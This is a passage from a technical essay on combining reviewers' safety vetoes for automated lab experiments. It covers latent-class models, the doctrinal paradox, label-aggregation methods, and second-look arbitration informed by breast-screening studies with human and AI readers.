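The basic Dawid–Skene model can't be relied on to identify the only reviewer who can recognise a particular hazard. It treats all hazards as one kind, and *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023) notes that it gives each worker the same reliability on every task.

When the model is fitted to many votes from this panel, the general hazards become its "hazardous" class because several reviewers veto them together. The pressure hazards end up in the "safe" class. The specialist vetoes 66 of the 980 proposals in that class (18 pressure hazards and 48 safe experiments), so her estimated false-veto rate is 6.7%. Her colleagues' estimated rate is 5%, so she looks like the least careful member of the panel.

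Suppose she now vetoes a proposal and the other four approve it. In the fitted model, the odds of a hazard start at 1 to 49. Her veto multiplies them by 0.70/0.067 = 10.4, and each approval multiplies them by 0.30/0.95 = 0.316:

(1/49) × 10.4 × 0.316⁴ ≈ 0.0021

That is a probability of about 0.2%.

With 20 pressure hazards and 960 safe experiments, the starting odds of a pressure hazard are 1 to 48. The specialist's veto multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18. Each approval multiplies them by 0.95/0.95 = 1, because her colleagues approve pressure hazards as often as safe experiments. The final odds are therefore 18/48 = 0.375, which makes the true probability about 27%. Including the small chance of a general hazard barely changes this.

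In 1,000 proposals, the specialist casts about 54 lone vetoes, of which about 15 concern real hazards. A laboratory using the fitted model would expect only 0.1 hazards among those 54 vetoes. It would override her unless it considered a missed hazard at least 474 times as bad as a false block, whereas the correct threshold is 2.6 times.

The laboratory couldn't detect this mistake from the votes. Her colleagues vote the same way on pressure hazards and safe experiments, so merging the two groups leaves everyone's votes independent within the merged class, as the model assumes. Apart from random variation, the model fits perfectly. Collecting more proposals, starting EM from other guesses or checking for dependent reviewers wouldn't help.

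The model's "hazardous" class doesn't mean what the laboratory thinks it means. *An intercomparison study of ELISAs*, which compares tests for a pig virus, points out that the observed tests define the classes in such a model. Janes and Pepe (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, argue that researchers can justify the model's assumptions only with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the test results arise.

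Medical researchers sometimes treat tests that detect different things as signs of one hidden condition. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, a study of a parasitic disease, combines a genital PCR test, a visual examination and a urine test. The urine test mainly detects parasite eggs rather than genital disease, but the study includes it because the same infection causes both. A pressure hazard and a toxic by-product usually have no such common cause, so there is less reason to treat them as one condition.

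### A separate hidden fact for each hazard type

The laboratory can instead give each type of hazard its own latent variable. Let *z*ₜ = 1 if a proposal has a hazard of type *t*, and let πₜ be the share of proposals that do. Reviewer *j* cites type *t* with probability *s*ⱼₜ when that hazard is present and *f*ⱼₜ when it is absent. The review form already records the type of hazard behind each veto, so the laboratory can calculate the odds for each type separately:

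odds of type *t* = πₜ/(1 − πₜ) × Πⱼ (likelihood ratio for reviewer *j*)

The ratio is *s*ⱼₜ/*f*ⱼₜ if the reviewer cites type *t* and (1 − *s*ⱼₜ)/(1 − *f*ⱼₜ) if they review the proposal without citing it. Converting the odds into a probability *h*ₜ for each type gives

P(any hazard) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − *h*ₜ)

if the types occur independently. The laboratory blocks the experiment when this exceeds the block threshold. It shouldn't check each type against the threshold separately. If five types of hazard each have a probability of 0.3%, none reaches a 1% threshold, but the chance that at least one is present is 1.5%. When some types are much more harmful than others, the laboratory can multiply each probability by the cost of that hazard and compare the total with the cost of blocking.

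Knowing the reason also makes the specialist's veto more informative. Suppose she cites pressure whenever she vetoes a real pressure hazard, but in only one in five of her mistaken vetoes. Her false-veto rate for pressure is then 1%, so a veto citing pressure multiplies the odds of a pressure hazard by 90. Even if nobody else objects, the probability of a pressure hazard is then about 65%, compared with 27% when her reason is unknown.

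*A Worker-Task Specialization Model for Crowdsourcing* (Kim, Lee and Chung, 2021) studies a model in which a worker's reliability depends on the type of task. Kim and colleagues tested it on 500 photographs of athletes from four sports. Fifty online workers each judged whether the athletes in 400 of the photographs were over 30. Kim and colleagues then assigned each worker to a sport based on the worker's accuracy on each sport. Workers were right 89% to 95% of the time on their assigned sport and 45% to 61% of the time on the others.

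Choosing each worker's sport from the same answers exaggerates the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Someone who guessed on 100 photographs from each sport would get only about 55% right in their best sport. Specialities overlapped more in a second test, in which workers judged whether films and series came out after 2018. The workers assigned to action, for example, were right 81% of the time on science fiction.

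One of the methods from Kim and colleagues identifies the specialists for a task as the group with the most lopsided answers. This makes sense when people outside their speciality guess, because their answers split about evenly. It would be dangerous for vetoes, because reviewers who don't recognise a pressure hazard nearly all approve the experiment, and the method could mistake them for the specialists.

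Another of their methods starts from known task types and measures how each group of workers answers each type. In simulations it came close to a benchmark that was given every worker's reliability, and it still beat the other practical methods when 10% of the task types were wrong. A laboratory could group proposals by features it knows beforehand, such as whether the experiment uses a sealed vessel or a toxic reagent, even though it can't know beforehand which hazards the experiment has.

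### What the extra detail costs in data

For five reviewers, the basic model has 11 parameters. With five hazard types, it has 55. A laboratory that has seen 20 hazards, divided evenly among the five types, also has only four examples of each. Even if it knew which four proposals contained a given type, an estimate of a reviewer's 70% sensitivity to that type would have a standard error of 23 percentage points.

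Collecting more votes reduces that error only if enough reviewers can recognise the hazard. Three reviewers are usually enough to fit the model, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) describes an exceptional set of parameter values for which they aren't. Pressure hazards are such an exception, because four of the five reviewers can't tell them from safe experiments. With only one pressure specialist, no number of votes would identify both how common pressure hazards are and how often she catches them, but with three specialists, the votes could.

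Kim and colleagues also calculate how many labels each task needs. If workers outside their speciality guess, this number grows in proportion to the number of types, or to its square under simple majority voting. If those workers do even slightly better than guessing, it doesn't grow with the number of types. It may therefore be worth teaching every reviewer the common signs of each hazard, even if they never become specialists.

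The laboratory can learn something about a lone specialist by comparing her vetoes across different groups of proposals. *Prior Precision, Prior Accuracy, and the Estimation of Disease Prevalence* recommends evaluating diagnostic tests alongside one reliable test, in several populations with different rates of disease. Suppose all 20 pressure hazards are among the 200 proposals that use a sealed vessel, and general hazards are equally common with and without one. The specialist would then veto 14.8% of the sealed-vessel proposals and 6.3% of the rest, while her colleagues would veto 6.3% of both.

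Her extra 8.5 percentage points equal the share of sealed-vessel proposals with a pressure hazard (10%) times the difference between her sensitivity and her false-veto rate (0.90 − 0.05). If the laboratory already trusts the 0.90, it can work out the 10%. But she would produce the same figures if sealed vessels made her nervous and none of these proposals were dangerous. To rule that out, the laboratory needs evidence other than the votes, such as small-scale pressure tests or proposals with known answers. With 50 known pressure hazards, the standard error of her sensitivity would be about 4 points.

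### Using declared competence as a prior

The laboratory can also ask reviewers which hazards they can judge. For diagnostic tests that tend to err together, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises that analysts should ideally specify the dependence beforehand, using knowledge of how the tests work. A laboratory can do the same by recording its reviewers' fields of expertise before it fits the model.

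The laboratory then turns each declaration into a prior. It might add nine imaginary vetoes and one imaginary approval of pressure hazards for a reviewer who claims to understand pressure, and one imaginary veto and 19 imaginary approvals for a reviewer who claims no such knowledge. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used a prior of this kind when it combined two language models' labels with the Dawid–Skene model. It gave right answers a prior weight of 2.0 and wrong ones 0.5, and started the model from 400 human-checked labels. It didn't test whether raters' claims of expertise are reliable.

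The votes contain so little information about the lone specialist's sensitivity that the prior largely determines the result. A mistaken prior could therefore persist through years of ordinary votes.

False claims of expertise do harm mainly through approvals. If one of the specialist's colleagues falsely claims to catch 90% of pressure hazards, the model treats that colleague's approval as strong evidence of safety and multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.1. After the specialist's lone veto, the model then assigns a hazard a probability of 4% instead of 27%. If all four colleagues make the claim, the probability falls to 0.3%, almost as low as when the model had only one kind of hazard.

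A false claim also gives a reviewer's mistaken vetoes too much weight. A reviewer with no special knowledge of pressure casts about 40 lone vetoes in 1,000 proposals, and about one of them concerns a real hazard. If the laboratory lets that reviewer block experiments alone, it loses about 39 experiments unnecessarily.

The laboratory should therefore test each claim, and a short test is often enough. A reviewer who catches 90% of pressure hazards has a 99% chance of spotting at least three of five known ones, while a reviewer who catches 5% has a 0.1% chance.

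If two people claim the same expertise, the laboratory can also compare their votes. Two genuine pressure specialists would both veto about 16 of the 20 pressure hazards, but a genuine specialist and a false one would agree on a veto for only about one hazard. Such low agreement would suggest that a claim is wrong, but not whose. Until the laboratory has tested a reviewer's claim, it is safer to count their pressure vetoes but ignore their approvals as evidence about pressure. This blocks some additional safe experiments, but it keeps a false specialist's approvals from outweighing the real specialist's vetoes.

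### Three vetoes for three reasons

Recording separate reasons creates another problem for a laboratory that counts votes instead of estimating probabilities, for example when three reviewers veto the same experiment, each because of a different hazard.

| Reviewer | Pressure hazard? | Toxic by-product? | Runaway heat? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Veto |
| B | No | Yes | No | Veto |
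| C | No | No | Yes | Veto |
| Majority | No | No | No | Block |

When the reviewers vote separately on each reason to block the experiment, the majority finds no hazard each time, so the experiment goes ahead. The same reviewers block it unanimously if they vote directly on the verdict. Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority decisions contradict one another, since the panel blocks an experiment in which the majority found no hazard.

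Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), it became known through work by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986, and the standard example is a contract dispute. A majority of judges find that a valid contract existed, and a majority find that the defendant broke it. But only a minority find both, so a majority find the defendant not liable. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) cites a real case, *Arizona v. Fulminante*, in which the US Supreme Court considered whether a confession had been coerced. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) states the paradox for any number of premises, which covers the three hazards here.

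Requiring a majority on each reason can allow an experiment that a majority on the verdict would block, but never the reverse. If a majority of reviewers cite the same hazard, they have all vetoed the experiment, so a majority on the verdict blocks it too. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) states the equivalent result for a court with two premises.

*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the error rates of majority votes on the verdict and majority votes on each reason. Its model has two premises, which a laboratory can read as "no pressure hazard" and "no toxic by-product", and each voter has the same probability of being right about each. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time in this model, voting on the verdict misses the hazard in 6.9% of experiments that have exactly one, and voting on each reason misses it in 9.3%.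 But voting on the verdict also blocks 30% of safe experiments, compared with 20% for voting on each reason.

Alabert and Farré give the rate of missed hazards a weight *w* and the rate of false blocks a weight 1 − *w*. With three voters, they prove that a majority on the verdict is better when *w* is greater than the voters' competence, which here is 0.8. A weight of 0.8 makes the first rate four times as important as the second. If safe experiments outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1, a majority on the verdict is better only when one missed hazard is worse than 196 false blocks (4 × 49).

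This result assumes that the reviewers are equally competent, so it doesn't cover hazards that only a specialist can recognise. Both methods are poor at catching those. A majority vote on the verdict caught 1.3% of the pressure hazards, and a majority vote on each reason can't catch more.

The probabilities for each hazard type are a better guide because they depend on which reviewer cited which hazard. Suppose each reviewer in the table is the panel's only specialist in the hazard they cite, and each hazard has a probability of 27% after the votes, as in the pressure example. The chance that at least one is present is 1 − 0.73³, or 61%. Now suppose instead that all three reviewers can recognise every hazard, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-veto rate of 0.05 for each type. Each hazard then has one veto and two informed approvals, so its probability is 2.8%, and the chance that at least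 one is present is 8%. A majority vote on the verdict would block the experiment in both cases, and a majority vote on each reason would run it in both, although the experiment is nearly eight times as likely to be hazardous in the first case.

### Separating group differences from careless votes

Some methods for combining labels treat every vote against the majority as waste. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predict which workers will disagree with an image's majority label and cancel their assignments before they label it. On two image datasets, this removed over 35% of the repeated labels and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers may contain useful information, but they measure accuracy only against the majority.

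A laboratory that copied this would learn to stop showing pressure hazards to the one person who can recognise them. Measured accuracy would barely fall, because the majority already labels nearly 99% of those hazards safe.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and argue that statistical models often mistake legitimate differences between people for errors. Keeping every dissenting vote isn't a full solution either, because some dissent really is careless. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate the two. Their model extends MACE by giving each group of people its own correct answer for each item. The probability that person *j* in group *k* gives item *i* the label *a* is

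θⱼ × [*a* = *T*ᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ) × ξⱼ(*a*)

Here *T*ᵢₖ is the group's correct label, and the square brackets equal 1 if *a* matches it and 0 otherwise. The person answers properly a fraction θⱼ of the time, and otherwise chooses *a* with probability ξⱼ(*a*). If a group's members repeatedly agree with one another but not with everyone else, the model infers that the group has a different correct answer. If a person also disagrees with their own group, the model lowers θⱼ.

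Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on 500 artificial items with two possible labels and five votes each. Of the 150 simulated voters, 80% belonged to a majority group and 20% to a minority. The researchers varied how often the two groups had different correct answers, and raised the average rate of careless voting from 0 to 25%. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other models recovered the majority's labels, but became less accurate on the minority's as the groups disagreed more often. NUTMEG's estimates of how careful each voter was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE's.

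NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as careless voting rose to its highest level. It also overestimated disagreement between the groups when disagreement was very rare and underestimated it when it was very common. The overestimate would matter in a laboratory, where most proposals are safe and specialists and non-specialists usually agree.

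The second experiment varied the size of the minority. When the minority made up 30% of voters, five votes per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's labels. At 10%, NUTMEG needed more than 15 votes per item to do as well. Random assignment explains much of the difference, because about 59% of items receive no minority vote when the minority is 10% of voters and each item gets five votes. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items rather than just collecting more votes. For a laboratory, this means sending every sealed-vessel proposal to a pressure specialist instead of choosing reviewers at random.

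In the third experiment, Ivey and colleagues took real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouped the raters by gender, age, race or education, and trained language models to predict how each group would rate a text. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave predictions closer to each group's actual ratings than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw ratings. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly.

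These groups are demographic, not fields of expertise, and nobody seems to have tested NUTMEG on reviewers with different technical knowledge. Giving each group its own correct answer also makes more sense for politeness than for pressure hazards, because two groups can reasonably disagree about whether an email is rude, but whether a vessel bursts doesn't depend on who reviewed the experiment. If a laboratory grouped its reviewers by expertise, it would have to treat each group's answer as a report on the hazards that group can recognise, then combine those reports into one probability that at least one hazard is present.

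Even then, NUTMEG could do little for a specialist who is the only member of her group. The model identifies careless votes largely by comparing members of the same group, so it could fit her lone vetoes equally well as her group's correct answers or as a habit of objecting.

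## Sending a lone veto to a second look

A laboratory can't tell from votes alone whether a specialist's lone veto is right, but someone else can check the reason she gave. The veto can therefore put the experiment on hold for a further review, called a *second look*, before the laboratory decides whether to block or release it.

The fifth reviewer vetoed the gas-forming reaction, which stops the robot from starting it. Another reviewer receives the exact version of the experiment she vetoed, her reason (gas could burst the sealed vessel) and the change that would lift the veto. He works out how much gas the reaction makes and how much pressure the vessel can take. If the pressure stays well below the limit, the laboratory releases the experiment. If a vented flask would remove the danger, the chemist submits a modified version for review. If no practical change would remove it, the laboratory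 blocks the experiment.

The second reviewer starts with a narrower question than the first five reviewers did. In the study by Plous and Herzog, a second committee's overall verdict was statistically unrelated to the first committee's, so asking one more person "Is this acceptable?" could add mostly noise. Two chemists are more likely to agree on a specific question, such as whether a litre of gas will burst a 20 mL vial.

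### How US animal-research committees handle one objection

US animal-research committees already do something similar. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2002) lets any member demand that the full committee review a proposal. If nobody does, the chair assigns it to one or more qualified members, called designated reviewers, who can approve it, require changes or send it to the full committee. Only the full committee can reject a proposal. For the full committee to approve one, more than half its members must attend and a majority of those present must vote for it.

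The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare's *Guidance to IACUCs Regarding Use of Designated Member Review (DMR)* (2009) adds that designated reviewers must be unanimous. They must all review the same version and agree to any change that one of them requests. A committee can't approve a proposal on the condition that the researcher changes it later, so work can't start until the reviewers have approved the revised version. The University of Rhode Island's *Use of DMR Subsequent to FCR* (2025) still requires unanimity.

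Under these rules, one designated reviewer can prevent a quick approval but can't reject the proposal alone. The full committee can then approve it over her objection. She is guaranteed a hearing, but its value depends on whether she can persuade her colleagues.

Suppose a laboratory's pressure specialist vetoes a hazardous experiment and her four colleagues approve it. If all five simply vote again, the majority will release the experiment. To block it, she must persuade at least two colleagues. If each has a 20% chance of being persuaded by her reason, she succeeds 18% of the time, and if each has a 50% chance, she succeeds 69% of the time. A laboratory that copies the committee vote should therefore give everyone the calculation behind her veto before the meeting.

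The 2002 policy has other rules that a laboratory could use. Committee members can't help decide on a project in which they have a conflicting interest, so the chemist who designed an experiment shouldn't do the second look. The committee may invite outside consultants, who advise but don't vote. If it withholds approval, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond.

### What second looks catch in breast screening

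The best measurements of second looks come from breast screening. Two people usually read each mammogram, and a woman whose image looks suspicious is referred for further tests. Later diagnoses show many of the cancers the readers missed.

Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, followed 106,093 mammograms from the southern Netherlands for two years. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read each one first. Two radiologists then read it without knowing what the radiographers thought. Duijm and colleagues could calculate what would have happened under several rules:

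| Rule | Referral rate | Cancers found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1.24% | 492 | 63.9% |
| Two radiologists who discuss disagreements | 1.36% | 528 | 68.6% |
| Two radiologists, refer if either is suspicious | 1.39% | 530 | 68.8% |
| Two radiologists with discussion, then a review of cases only the radiographers flagged | 1.48% | 564 | 73.2% |
| One radiologist and two radiographers, refer on any positive reading | 1.96% | 579 | 75.2% |
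| Two radiologists and two radiographers, refer on any positive reading | 2.04% | 592 | 76.9% |

Only the fourth rule was used in practice. Even after the radiologists discussed a case, any one of them who still wanted to refer the woman could do so, so the decision wasn't a majority vote. Compared with referring every positive reading, discussion avoided 25 referrals but missed two more cancers.

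The review of the radiographers' cases most resembles a second look at a lone veto. The radiographers had flagged 713 mammograms that the radiologists hadn't referred. Two radiologists looked at these again, this time knowing what the radiographers had seen. They referred 122, and 36 of those women had cancer. Referring the other 591 would have found 28 more cancers.

The second look therefore caught 36 of 64 cancers (56%) and referred 86 of the 649 women without cancer (13%). The reviewers could see the stated reason, and either of them could refer a woman, yet they missed 28 cancers that somebody had already pointed out. Catching those 28 would have meant referring another 563 women without cancer, about 20 for each cancer.

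The second radiologists in this study were not fully blinded to the first. They tried not to look at the first opinion before forming their own, but Duijm and colleagues acknowledge that it may have influenced them. Some apparent agreement may therefore be copying. Copying hides disagreements, so those cases never reach a second look, and the measured difference between discussing disagreements and referring all of them would be too small. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found signs of such copying, particularly when the first reader wanted to refer the woman.

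In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) studied 99,013 mammograms that two radiologists read without seeing each other's opinions. The programme referred every woman whom either radiologist flagged. The first reader's 2,928 referrals found 616 cancers. The second reader added 612 referrals, which found 82 more cancers, with about 6.5 false alarms for each. This strongly supports taking one reader's objection seriously, although Coolen and colleagues note that some of the small extra cancers might never have harmed the women.

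They didn't test what a third reader would have done with the disagreements. The Norwegian programme sends disagreements to a discussion, and consults a third radiologist if the first two can't agree. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, analysed the results for 487,118 women. Of these, 35,818 had been flagged by only one radiologist. The discussions referred 8,810 of them, of whom 697 had cancer, and released the other 27,008. Among the released women, 97 cancers appeared before the next screening and another 243 were found at that screening.

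The discussions caught 88% of the cancers that one radiologist had flagged if we count only the cancers that appeared between screenings, and 67% if we count both groups. Both figures are approximate because some of the later cancers may not have existed yet and not every woman came back. The released women still had 2.4 times the odds of a cancer before the next screening compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

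### When the lone objector is an AI model

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system replaced the second human reader for 45,602 women from two London screening centres. Pairs of human readers then decided the cases that needed arbitration, the screening equivalent of a second look. The study used old images, so the decisions didn't affect anyone's care.

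If either the first reader or the AI system could refer a woman, the pair caught 65.4% of cancers, compared with 55.7% for two human readers. These figures look low because they include cancers found up to 39 months later. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% with the AI system and 48.0% with two human readers. Arbitration removed most of the false alarms but also nearly all of the AI system's advantage. The loss was greatest for cancers found at the next screening three years later, where sensitivity fell from 34.0% to 8.1%.

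The arbitrators overruled the AI system on 93 women who had cancer. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of them. In 24 of those 84 cases, the system had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the arbitrators still released the woman. In another 36, it had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who checked only the marked spot would have been right to find nothing there.

A reviewer can veto a reaction because of gas when the real danger is a toxic by-product. The second reviewer should begin with the stated reason but, if it is wrong, should at least reread the whole proposal before releasing the experiment.

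Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, call for more research on how people handle AI findings that conflict with their own. They work at Google, which built the system, and naturally emphasise trust and better explanations. The evidence also fits a simpler account, that the system sometimes detects patterns human readers can't see even after it points to them. This would be the same problem as the pressure specialist's, and better explanations would only partly solve it.

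A second look doesn't always discard so many correct warnings. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues report that sending only low-suspicion disagreements to a third reader lowers the referral rate without lowering the cancer detection rate or sensitivity. A laboratory could likewise give a second look to vetoes with a low recorded severity, and block experiments outright for the short list of hazards on which it has agreed to absolute vetoes.

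### From mammograms to experiments

The finding most likely to hold in a laboratory is that a second reviewer will sometimes overrule a lone objector who is right. The error rates probably won't carry over, because radiologists all look for the same disease on the same image, while chemists reviewing an experiment may need entirely different knowledge to recognise pressure, toxicity or runaway heat.

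A referred woman also has more images taken and perhaps a biopsy, which usually settle the question. A laboratory could similarly run a small test, such as a hundredth of the reaction behind a shield, and measure the pressure. If a lone veto leads to such a test instead of blocking the experiment, a mistaken veto only delays the experiment by an afternoon. Tests can miss things too. In the Swiss programme that *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* describes, further investigation had already missed 13.5% of the cancers that appeared between screenings.

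Unlike a mammogram, an experiment can be redesigned to make it safer, for example by using a vented flask. But a missed cancer may still turn up at the next screening in time to treat it, whereas once a vessel bursts it is too late to prevent the harm. A laboratory should therefore accept more false alarms per missed hazard than a screening programme does per missed cancer, at least for hazards that could injure someone.

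### The second look in the running example

In the original running example, with 20 general hazards and 980 safe experiments, at least one of the five reviewers vetoes about 242 proposals. Suppose all of these go to a second reviewer who catches 90% of hazards and wrongly blocks 5% of safe experiments, regardless of how the first five voted. The laboratory then misses 2.0 hazards and blocks 11 safe experiments. The 2-of-5 rule misses 0.6 hazards and blocks 22 safe experiments, so it is better whenever one missed hazard is worse than about eight false blocks.

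The second look does badly here because most general hazards draw several vetoes, and the second reviewer alone can overrule them all. The laboratory can fix this by blocking an experiment outright when two or more reviewers veto it and sending only lone vetoes to the second reviewer. It then misses 0.1 hazards and blocks 32 safe experiments, and the second reviewer reviews 200 cases instead of 242.

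The second look is more valuable for hazards that only one reviewer can recognise. With the 20 pressure hazards added, and 960 safe experiments, the results are:

| Rule | General hazards missed, out of 20 | Pressure hazards caught, out of 20 | Safe experiments blocked, out of 960 | Total harm, if a missed hazard equals 100 false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 22 | 1,746 |
| Any veto blocks | 0.05 | 18.4 | 217 | 385 |
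| Any veto gets a second look | 2.0 | 16.5 | 11 | 562 |
| Two vetoes block, a lone veto gets a second look | 0.1 | 16.9 | 31 | 355 |

In the third row, the second reviewer confirms 90% of the 18.4 pressure hazards that draw a veto, nearly five times as many as 2-of-5 catches. This assumes that he can recognise a pressure hazard once somebody has pointed it out. If he misses them as often as the specialist's colleagues do and confirms only 5%, the rule in the third row catches 0.9 pressure hazards, fewer than 2-of-5 does, and the rule in the fourth catches 4.1.

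The assumed sensitivity of 90% is also higher than any in the Dutch or Norwegian figures. With the rates from the Dutch review (56% and 13%), the rule in the last row would catch 11.8 pressure hazards and block 48 safe experiments. Its total harm would be about 900, still well below that of 2-of-5 but more than twice that of blocking on every veto.

If a missed hazard is as bad as 100 false blocks, a second reviewer who wrongly blocks 5% of safe experiments must catch at least 88% of the hazards behind lone vetoes to do better than blocking every experiment that gets a lone veto. If a missed hazard is only as bad as 20 false blocks, catching 40% is enough. A laboratory that can't find a good enough second reviewer should let a lone veto block an experiment, at least when the reviewer who cast it has passed a test on the hazard they cite.

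All of this assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first votes. Hazards that four people overlooked are probably harder to spot than average, so the real results would tend to be worse. Reading the specialist's reason should help the second reviewer, but the Dutch radiologists also knew the reason.

As in Norway, released cases are still riskier than those nobody flagged. Under the rule in the last row, about 1 in 120 experiments released after a lone veto is hazardous, compared with about 1 in 440 that nobody vetoed. The laboratory can reasonably run the released experiments at a small scale first, or when nobody is near the equipment.

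### Who decides, and who has to prove what

When two people in the laboratory understand the hazard, the one who didn't cast the veto decides, provided they have no stake in the experiment. When the objector is the only specialist, the choice within the laboratory is between a reviewer who can't assess her reason and the objector herself. An outside expert is often the best choice, and the laboratory can arrange for one in advance for each hazard that only one panel member understands. Without an expert, a non-specialist should be able to release the experiment only on physical evidence, such as a pressure measurement from a smaller run.

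The Animal Welfare Institute, an advocacy group, opposed a proposal to give one reviewer the final decision on animal research, arguing that the benefit of having several reviewers is debate between people of different backgrounds. A practical compromise is to let one second reviewer keep a block or approve a modification, but to require two people to release an experiment over a standing objection. If two second reviewers each catch 90% of hazards and miss them independently, both would miss only 1%. Together they would also wrongly block nearly 10% of the safe experiments they see, compared with 5% for one reviewer.

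The burden of proof can matter as much as who decides. The laboratory can ask the second reviewer whether the reviewer who vetoed the experiment has shown that it is dangerous, or whether anyone has shown that it is safe. A second reviewer who is unsure will release the experiment under the first question and hold it under the second.

The second question suits hazards that could injure someone. In the simple signal-detection model used earlier for cautious reviewers, a reviewer who catches 90% of hazards with a 5% false-veto rate could catch about 99% with a 30% rate just by demanding more evidence of safety. With that reviewer, the last rule in the table would block about 80 safe experiments instead of 31, but it would catch 18.2 pressure hazards, and its total harm would fall from 355 to about 260. Demanding that much evidence would be far too cautious for a hazard that could only ruin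 a cheap sample, and there the objector should have to make her case.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial that set the burden in a similar way. When human readers decided not to refer a woman and an AI system disagreed, two or three senior readers looked again. Their instructions were to refer women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with plainly suspicious findings. This makes sense after an initial decision not to refer, because a second look under the same standard would tend to repeat it.

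Reviewers will probably vote differently once they know that a veto leads to a second look. A chemist who kept small doubts to herself when a veto cancelled a colleague's experiment may now raise them, which is useful as long as the second reviewer can keep up. She may also approve more casually because she expects somebody else to catch her mistakes. Coolen and colleagues likewise said they couldn't be sure how their first readers would perform alone, because those readers knew that a second radiologist would read every image.

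### Time limits and a full queue

A hold with no deadline can block an experiment indefinitely, and nobody has to justify it. Animal-research committees set deadlines, but these are slow. Under the University of Southern Mississippi's *Designated Reviewer Process*, members have four working days to comment or demand a full review, and designated reviewers have five to respond and another two to check the researcher's changes. If the designated reviewers can't agree, the full committee takes over. The Forsyth Institute (2023) defers a proposal to the next scheduled meeting if its designated reviewers can't agree to approve it.

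Eleven working days is too long to wait when a robot could start the experiment this afternoon. A laboratory could aim to finish an ordinary second look within one working day, or within a week if somebody has to run a test. If the deadline passes without a decision, the experiment should go to a named person with more authority. It should never start automatically, because then an experiment could go ahead just because the reviewers were busy.

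A laboratory can estimate how much work second looks will add before it adopts the procedure. With the pressure hazards included, about 211 proposals in 1,000 receive exactly one veto. If arbitrating a case takes five times as long as one ordinary reading, as Warren and colleagues assumed, the second looks would add about 21% to the work of the 5,000 first reviews. At 40 proposals a day and an hour per second look, they would fill one person's working day.

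New reviewers can overwhelm that person. When Warren and colleagues replaced a human reader with the AI system, arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added an AI system to two human readers, and the cases for discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264. The extra 861 cases contained 10 cancers that neither human had flagged. In the running example, a sixth reviewer that vetoed 20% of safe experiments would raise the second looks from about eight a day to nearly 13, so a person who can handle eight would fall almost five further behind every day.

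If the queue fills up, the safer default is to leave the experiments on hold and have the selector propose something else. Releasing the oldest cases is the worst response, because about 1 in 14 of the experiments held for a lone veto is hazardous in the example with pressure hazards. Raising the number of vetoes needed to trigger a second look would shorten the queue only by removing the lone-veto cases the laboratory created it for.

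A full queue should also slow the selector down, since the selector may keep proposing near-copies of an experiment on hold. The laboratory can pause proposals that closely resemble a held one and let the second reviewer decide on the group. If he finds that the vessel is the problem, one decision may settle twenty reactions that differ only by a few degrees, provided he checks that the reason applies to each.

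The second reviewer should usually begin with the experiments the campaign needs most, because delaying those sets it back the most. The most dangerous experiments don't have to come first, since an experiment on hold can't hurt anyone. However, a veto should be reviewed immediately if its reason also applies to something already running, for example if gas could burst the vial in a queued experiment and the robot is already heating an identical vial.

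## Training the constraint on the combined vetoes

A second look settles only one experiment, but the constraint has to cover every candidate the selector considers, possibly thousands. Let *x* be an experiment's description and *q*(*x*) the constraint's estimate of the probability that the experiment is hazardous. The laboratory can train *q* on a yes-or-no label or a probability for each past proposal, on all the raw votes together, or on each reviewer's votes separately.

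### Hard labels and hazard probabilities

With hard labels, a voting rule turns the votes on past proposal *i* into *y*ᵢ = 1 (hazardous) or 0 (safe), and a classifier learns to predict that label from the description. Training makes this loss, known as cross-entropy, as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [*y*ᵢ log *q*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *q*(*x*ᵢ))]

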